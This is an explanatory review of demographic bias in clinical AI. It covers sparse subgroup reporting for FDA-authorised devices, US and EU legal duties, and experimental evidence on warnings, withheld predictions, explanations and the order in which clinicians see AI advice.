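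A hospital choosing an AI system usually cannot look up how accurate it is for women or for Black patients. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each medical device it authorizes. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the summaries of all 168 AI devices authorized in 2024. Only 43.5% gave the sex of the patients in the tests, and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity, up from 3.6% in an earlier review of devices authorized from 1995 to 2023.

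Those percentages show who took part in the tests, not how well the device worked for them. A maker can report that 12% of the test patients were Black without reporting how many cases of disease the device missed among them.

Results by group are rarer. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) found 545 published studies that tested commercial AI products for radiology. Only 77 gave both the number of patients in each group and the product's results for them. Of those 77, 59 did so by sex and eight by race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not detectably more likely than older ones to give such results, and studies paid for by the manufacturer were no different from the rest.

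Walston and colleagues also calculate the largest gap between groups that is consistent with an overall figure. Suppose a product detects disease in 84 of 100 sick patients, 47 of whom are women. If all 16 missed patients were women, it would have detected disease in only 31 of the 47, or 66%. If 14 of the 100 were Asian, the product could have missed all 14 and still have the same overall result. These are worst cases, not estimates, but a hospital that sees only the 84% figure cannot rule them out.

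Publishing more tables would not be enough if the groups were too small to compare. For products that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays, Walston and colleagues estimate that a reasonably precise comparison between the sexes requires about 139 women and 139 men with the disease. If 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis, that means testing about 1,400 women and 1,400 men. Fourteen of the 21 datasets they examined were probably too small.

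There is even less evidence about effects on patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials. Nine of these trials reported an analysis by patient group, including five by sex and three by race or ethnicity. Some trials excluded certain groups of patients, and 42% of the heart-device trials excluded pregnant women.

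The figure of three devices in the paper's title is probably too low. The researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, a method that can miss trials that began after a device was authorized. But missed trials are unlikely to change the main finding, because the vast majority of devices had no registered trial.

Japanese data suggest that makers can report results by subgroup when they choose to. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the approved products it examined reported accuracy by age, sex or ethnicity, but three reported it by scanner brand. One of these, a system for finding lung nodules, detected 65% of them on one manufacturer's scanners and 69% on another's.

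Researchers who compare groups often find differences. Almarie and colleagues cite a review in which nine of 11 studies of AI for heart disease found significant differences in performance between racial and ethnic groups. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a review of medical imaging in the United States, also reports differences for several systems. These reviews cannot show how common gaps are among all the devices in use, because few studies publish results by group and researchers may be more likely to publish when they find a gap.

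The FDA's list also leaves out many tools that hospitals use, including the Epic Sepsis Model and general-purpose LLMs. *EQUITRIAGE* and *Disparity Laundering* tested LLMs for emergency triage on past cases, not on patients whom a nurse had assessed with AI advice.

### The US duty to look for discrimination

Even when a summary includes results by group, it may not say who must act on them, according to *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*. Other laws assign some of that responsibility. The table summarizes the main US and European rules as of December 2026.

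| Rule | Hospital | Developer | Clinician | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (US) | Identify tools that use race, sex or other protected traits, and reduce the risk of discrimination | No duty unless it receives federal health funding | Same duties as a hospital if the clinician's own practice receives federal funding | In force, but enforcement uncertain |
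| Certification of health software (US) | No duty | Under the 2024 rule, tell users how it built and tested its predictive tools | No duty | Requirements loosened in 2026 |
| AI Act (EU) | Assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems | Check data for bias and make human oversight possible | Oversees the system on the hospital's behalf | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |

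Section 1557 bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule, § 92.210, that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". These include tools for screening, risk prediction, diagnosis and treatment planning, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI*. Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* reports that the rule also covers tools that don't use software, such as a triage flowchart.

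Under § 92.210, hospitals must not discriminate through their use of such tools. Since May 1, 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, sex or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one they find.

The duty to search therefore depends on a tool's inputs, not its results. A hospital would not have to search for a chest X-ray classifier that receives only the image, even if the classifier missed more disease in Black patients. The cost-prediction tool that Obermeyer studied did not use race, but a hospital would still have had to identify it because it used age and sex. The general ban on discrimination applies to both tools, but a hospital that never measures errors by group is unlikely to notice a violation.

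"Reasonable efforts" is also a flexible standard. When HHS issued the rule, it said it would consider a hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as intended, what the developer had disclosed, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. The rule does not require a hospital to calculate or publish miss rates by race or sex.

A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulations on October 22, 2025, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.210 is not on the list of affected provisions in the Federal Register (2026), and according to the notice, the other provisions remain in force.

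It is less clear whether HHS will enforce the rule. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* cites changing policy priorities, a reorganization of the department and the removal of online compliance guidance.

A second change could weaken protection against racial gaps. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it was ending liability for disparate impact under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The change took effect immediately, without a public comment period, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

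The cost-prediction tool is a good example of disparate impact. It did not use race, and its developer had an ordinary business reason to predict cost. Under the revised Title VI regulations, its effect on Black patients would not by itself make a hospital liable.

The change did not repeal § 92.210, so hospitals still have to look for tools that use protected traits. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, and HHS could now interpret the bans in both laws as covering only intentional discrimination. Section 1557's ban on sex discrimination comes from Title IX, which the July rule did not change. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) discusses what the change could mean for racial and ethnic health disparities.

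### What software developers must tell US hospitals

Another HHS rule from 2024 covered developers of certified electronic record systems, which most US hospitals use. From January 2025, a developer that supplied a predictive tool with its record system had to give users information that could help them judge the tool, including its purpose, its training data, its known risks and how the developer had tested its accuracy and fairness. The rule did not set a minimum standard of fairness or require developers to supply the same information for tools that hospitals bought from other companies.

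In December 2025, HHS proposed removing these disclosure requirements. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, reports that looser certification rules will cut developers' costs but force hospitals to find their own ways to vet clinical AI. Large academic hospitals may manage this. A small hospital with few patients from some groups could not measure a gap precisely even with the staff, so it depends more on what the developer discloses. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts.

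### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively. These people must be able to remain aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it.

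Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These will often be clinicians who use the system, but the hospital has the legal duty to arrange the oversight.

Awareness may not be enough to prevent errors. The physicians in Qazi's experiment had been trained to use AI, but they still made worse diagnoses when an LLM's suggestions contained errors. A hospital could therefore meet the training requirement without showing that its clinicians can catch the system's mistakes.

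Other articles deal more directly with gaps between groups. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. Article 13 requires a system's instructions to state its performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate", which leaves room for argument. Under Article 15, developers of systems that keep learning after they go on the market must reduce the risk that biased outputs will become inputs for later use. This could happen when a system learns from decisions it has influenced.

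None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including triage of emergency patients. The 2028 date is for AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, which in the original Act included many medical devices. An AI system that reads mammograms could have to meet the requirements eight months later than one that sorts patients in an emergency department.

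## Trials of ways to reduce the combined error

A mistaken AI-assisted diagnosis can come from the clinician's judgement, the AI system, or how the clinician uses the system's advice. Researchers have tested remedies for all three but have seldom measured whether a remedy narrows the gap between groups of patients.

### Training clinicians about implicit bias

Eight US states require implicit bias training as part of clinicians' continuing education, according to *The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers* (Hagiwara, Duffy and colleagues, 2024). The paper reviews 77 studies of such training for clinicians and students. The programs lasted just under six hours on average, and about half were completed in a single day.

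Most of the studies measured attitudes or beliefs. Only five checked whether clinicians behaved differently afterwards, and none measured what happened to patients. Thirty studies tested the same people before and after training without a comparison group, so participants may have learned which answers the trainers wanted. Seven studies assigned people to training at random, and three of those found a significant change in attitudes or behavior.

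Hardly any studies have tested whether training improves care, so we can't conclude that it fails. But Hagiwara and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it works. Implicit prejudice, an automatic dislike of a group, is linked to how well clinicians communicate with patients, but recent reviews found little evidence that it affects which treatments they recommend. Training that reduced prejudice might therefore improve communication without changing treatment. About two-thirds of the training studies did not report whether they targeted prejudice or stereotypes.

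Any effect may also fade. An earlier review, *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care*, found no intervention that achieved a lasting reduction in implicit bias. *Self-reported impacts one year after a brief health equity/implicit bias course* (2025) followed academic clinicians for longer than most studies do, but it relied on their own accounts, and clinicians may sincerely report treating patients more fairly when their decisions have not changed.

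### Changing how clinicians decide

*Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* (2025) reviews 38 studies from healthcare, law, education and other workplaces. It includes only studies that measured decisions, such as treatments, verdicts, grades and hires. Changes to the decision process, such as fixed protocols, scoring rubrics and different ways of presenting information, consistently worked better than attempts to change attitudes or awareness.

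A protocol might require a troponin test for every patient over 50 with chest pain. A physician who thinks of heart attacks as a male problem would then have less opportunity to skip the test for a woman. The protocol would still fail if the triage nurse had recorded her chest pain as anxiety. Centola's peer networks, which showed clinicians their colleagues' risk estimates, also changed the information clinicians had when making a decision.

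Most of the 38 studies used simulated decisions, and the review accepted members of the public who played a professional role, such as mock jurors. The studies also come from different fields, so some interventions may have looked better because they were tested on easier problems.

### Setting separate cutoffs for the AI system

Developers can reduce an AI system's own errors by training it on better labels or, with a team of agents, by showing each agent a different version of the patient. Some chest X-ray classifiers, which give each image a score, may need only a different cutoff for which scores count as disease.

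Suppose a classifier scores one group's patients 10 points lower than another's, whether they are sick or healthy. It ranks patients equally well within each group, but a shared cutoff of 50 misses more of the lower-scored group's sick patients. Lowering that group's cutoff to 40 would equalize the two groups' error rates without retraining.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports that racial gaps in chest X-ray models usually appear in false alarm rates at a shared cutoff, rather than in how well the models rank images. At two hospitals that recorded race, none of 117 models showed a significant racial difference in ranking. At the shared cutoff, false alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median difference was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the disease at the first hospital and 6 at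 the second. The pattern was the same in 299 further models, including some trained on racially balanced data.

The gap was twice as large at one hospital as at the other, so each hospital would probably have to choose its own cutoffs, using enough patients from every group. Separate cutoffs also require the system to use the patient's race, which would make it subject to the US duty to identify tools that do so. Separate cutoffs cannot correct label bias, because hospitals would choose them using the same faulty labels. The paper tested models alone, so it does not show what clinicians would do with the adjusted results.

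### Warning people about AI errors

If an AI system still makes mistakes, the cheapest way for a hospital to try to stop clinicians from accepting them is a warning. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. In the first, 175 university students with an average age of 18.5 looked at images of tissue and decided whether dark or light cells were more common, which determined whether the patient had the disease.

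An AI system advised the students on 60 images. It was wrong on ten, all with 40% dark cells, much as a biased system might repeatedly fail on one kind of patient. The students then classified more images without its advice.

| What the students read about the AI | Errors on the 40% images, with AI | Errors on the 40% images, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
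| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |

The warning did not make students noticeably worse on images where the AI was right. But its benefit was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted part. The differences after that part, which would show whether students had learned the AI's bias, could have been due to chance. Students who read "20% wrong" did not do significantly better than those who read "80% correct", although Vicente and Matute stress that a message should emphasize errors instead of accuracy.

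The second experiment, with 198 people, gives better evidence that a warning can prevent people from learning the AI's bias. People who saw a general message about possible errors and biases acquired less of the bias. In the third experiment, however, people who received both the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without AI. The task was easy, so they had little to gain from advice, but a clinician with a difficult case might benefit overall.

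Knowing how often a system errs may also be less useful than knowing when it is likely to err. The students who had read nothing about accuracy later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet they had followed its wrong advice more often than the other students. Clinicians warned that a system often misses heart attacks in women would know where to look for its errors, but these experiments did not test such a warning.

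### Withholding advice that may be wrong

A system can also hide its less reliable predictions and leave those decisions to the clinician. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read vignettes adapted from the records of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure or COPD.

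Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. About half saw all the AI's predictions. For the others, the system hid its wrong predictions and displayed "the model defers to you". The table covers only the diseases for which the AI's prediction was wrong or, in a few cases, right but hidden.

| | Correct decisions | Patients without the disease who received treatment | Patients with the disease who did not |
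|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have assumed that a disease was absent when the AI showed no prediction for it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that a missing prediction did not mean this. They may also have focused on the diseases for which the AI did show a prediction.

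The rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42% is less certain than the comparison between showing and hiding predictions, which was randomized. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to later errors.

When the AI withheld advice, clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed treatments at a rate only 2 percentage points higher than when they worked without the AI, compared with 13 points higher for other clinicians. This suggests that practice with such tools might help, but the clinicians who had used them were also older and more likely to be physicians.

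A real system would probably do worse than this one. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so clinicians never saw a wrong one. In a hospital, the system would have to use its own uncertainty to estimate which predictions were likely to be wrong. The main results also do not separate patients by race or sex.

### How a better average can hide a wider gap

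A remedy's average benefit, like an AI system's overall accuracy, depends mostly on the largest group of patients. Withholding uncertain predictions is particularly risky for smaller groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) explains that AI systems tend to be less confident about small groups because they have less data on them. Withholding these predictions would therefore leave a larger share of these patients to the clinician's unaided judgement.

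In a hypothetical example, group B makes up 10% of all patients with a disease. The AI is uncertain about 40% of the sick patients in group B and 10% of those in group A. Clinicians who see its advice miss 10% of sick patients in either group when the AI is confident, and 30% when it is uncertain. If the system hides the advice when the AI is uncertain, the share missed in those cases depends on how well clinicians diagnose alone.

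| Uncertain advice | Group A miss rate | Group B miss rate | Gap | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 12% | 18% | 6 points | 12.6% |
| Hidden, and clinicians alone miss 20% in both groups | 11% | 14% | 3 points | 11.3% |
| Hidden, and clinicians alone miss 20% in group A and 40% in group B | 11% | 22% | 11 points | 12.1% |

Hiding the advice halves the gap in miss rates between the groups if clinicians judge both equally well, but nearly doubles it if they are much worse at recognizing the disease in group B. The average miss rate falls in both cases, so a hospital that looked only at the average would count both as improvements.

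The gap could widen further if clinicians miss more diagnoses in patients for whom the system hides the AI's advice. In Jabbour's experiment, they missed an extra 11% of these patients. The same effect here would add about 1 percentage point to group A's miss rate and more than 4 to group B's.

The opposite problem arises when a system is confidently wrong about a group, because it then shows the bad advice instead of withholding it. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested classifiers on five datasets of images and text. On one text dataset, when the system answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the most errors and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group. On a dataset of face photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the system answered fewer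 cases.

One of the collections contained chest X-rays of patients who might have fluid around a lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, many of whom are still undiagnosed. Jones and colleagues did not group these patients by race, but a system trained on biased labels could be wrong about women with similar confidence.

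A system could show uncertain advice with a yellow warning flag instead of hiding it. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) prefer this option under UK discrimination law because every case still gets a prediction. Their examples are lending and the risk of reoffending, and they say it is uncertain whether the flags would improve decisions.

A system could also list several possible answers, with a longer list when its prediction is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports three randomized experiments that gave such lists to paid volunteers. The lists improved the volunteers' accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others.

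A common way to make these lists fair is to have them include the right answer equally often for every group. In the experiments, this made the benefits more unequal, because the system had to give longer lists for the groups that were harder for it to classify, and a longer list narrows the choice less. Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the lists equally long on average instead. The volunteers were not clinicians, but the same problem could affect a physician who received two possible diagnoses for one patient and eight for another.

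### Explaining the advice

Clinicians might catch more mistakes if they could see an AI system's reasoning. Image heatmaps did little to protect the clinicians in Jabbour's earlier experiment, but an LLM can explain a diagnosis in words. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats of GPT-4 advice with 101 US radiologists, who had almost 14 years of experience on average. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases with CT or MRI images, either without AI or with one of the three formats.

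| Format | Accuracy compared with no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points | 75% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked, with reasons | +2.5 points | 65% for the first on the list |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% |

Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that this format helps physicians find and correct an LLM's errors. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so radiologists may have done better partly because the advice was better. Among cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

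The ranked lists seemed to make radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave the same answer 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for the other formats. However, GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list and in only four with step-by-step reasoning, and radiologists might have made the same extra errors alone.

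The best format for AI advice may depend on the task. In Xu's experiment on skin disease, primary care physicians improved most when they saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The 8-point disadvantage of LLM explanations could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.27), though Zewe reports it as a finding. The explanations did make the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely.

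Neither experiment shows which format best narrows a gap between groups, because the published gaps in Xu's experiment combine all the formats and Spitzer's compared overall accuracy. Explanations could also be less reliable for some patients. *Are Explanations Faithful Across Skin Tones?* tested whether heatmaps reflect what skin classifiers use, and found that any difference between skin tones depends heavily on the classifier and on how researchers measure it.

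### Deciding before seeing the advice

Clinicians might be less likely to anchor on AI advice if they commit to a diagnosis before they see it. In a trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they used it as a second opinion and 85% when they saw its opinion first. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

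The AI scored 87% alone, so seeing its opinion early usually meant seeing good advice. Deciding before seeing the advice should matter more when the advice is wrong. Xu and colleagues also randomly varied the order, and the physicians' final accuracy was about the same either way. But when physicians saw the AI's suggestion first, more of them depended on it, meaning they were right only on photographs where it was right. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, among those who received LLM explanations.

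Xu and colleagues go too far in calling this clear evidence for having clinicians decide first. Each physician saw only two or three wrong suggestions. The task was also so hard that even a physician who ignored the AI would probably have missed those cases and so appeared to rely on it.

Clinicians who commit to a diagnosis may still give it up when an AI system disagrees. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI system's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 79% of the time, and 96% of the answers they accepted were correct. But based on the published counts, the AI contradicted a correct first diagnosis at most 46 times. In 13 of those cases, or at least 28%, the clinician ended up with a wrong diagnosis.

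A small comparison in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) suggests that making a diagnosis before using the AI can lead physicians to agree with it more. Five specialists who first made their own diagnosis later agreed strongly with the system, while six physicians who used it from the start stayed more independent. But there were only 11 participants, and only the second group included residents, so the difference could reflect who the physicians were rather than when they used the AI.

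The order also affects the AI. In Everett's analysis, it was much more likely to repeat the clinician's diagnoses when it answered second. In one workflow from *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), the LLM analyzes the case first and asks for the clinician's reasoning only near the end. A hospital could keep the two opinions independent by having clinicians record a diagnosis that the LLM cannot see, then comparing it with the LLM's.

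### Remedies tested on a race or gender gap

The table shows which remedies researchers have tested for their effect on differences between groups of patients.

| Remedy | Tested on | What the test measured | Effect on a race or gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias training | Clinicians and students | Mostly attitudes | No evidence from patient outcomes |
| Seeing colleagues' estimates | 840 clinicians, without AI | Treatment choices | Gap between a white man and a Black woman no longer significant |
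| Describing a risk instead of recommending an action | 438 clinicians | Decisions to call the police | No significant gap, but weak evidence that the format reduced it for Black men |
| AI with similar accuracy across skin tones | 153 primary care physicians | Diagnoses | Gap by skin tone fell from 4.6 to 2.9 points, which could be chance |
| Predicting illness instead of cost | Hospital records | Patients selected for extra care | Black patients' share rose from 14.1% to 26.7% |
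| Giving each AI agent a different version of the patient | AI alone | Triage decisions | Stated race could no longer change the decision |
| Warnings, withheld advice, step-by-step explanations or deciding first | Students or clinicians, depending on the remedy | Decisions | No known result |

Researchers could test the remedies in the last row by repeating the existing experiments and randomly varying the patient's stated race or gender. They would need many more decisions to detect a change in the gap than a change in average accuracy.

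The peer networks would also need to be tested again with AI, because they work only if some clinicians start with accurate estimates. If everyone in a network first saw the same mistakenly low AI risk score for a Black woman, most of their estimates might be too low, and sharing them would spread the AI's error instead of correcting it.
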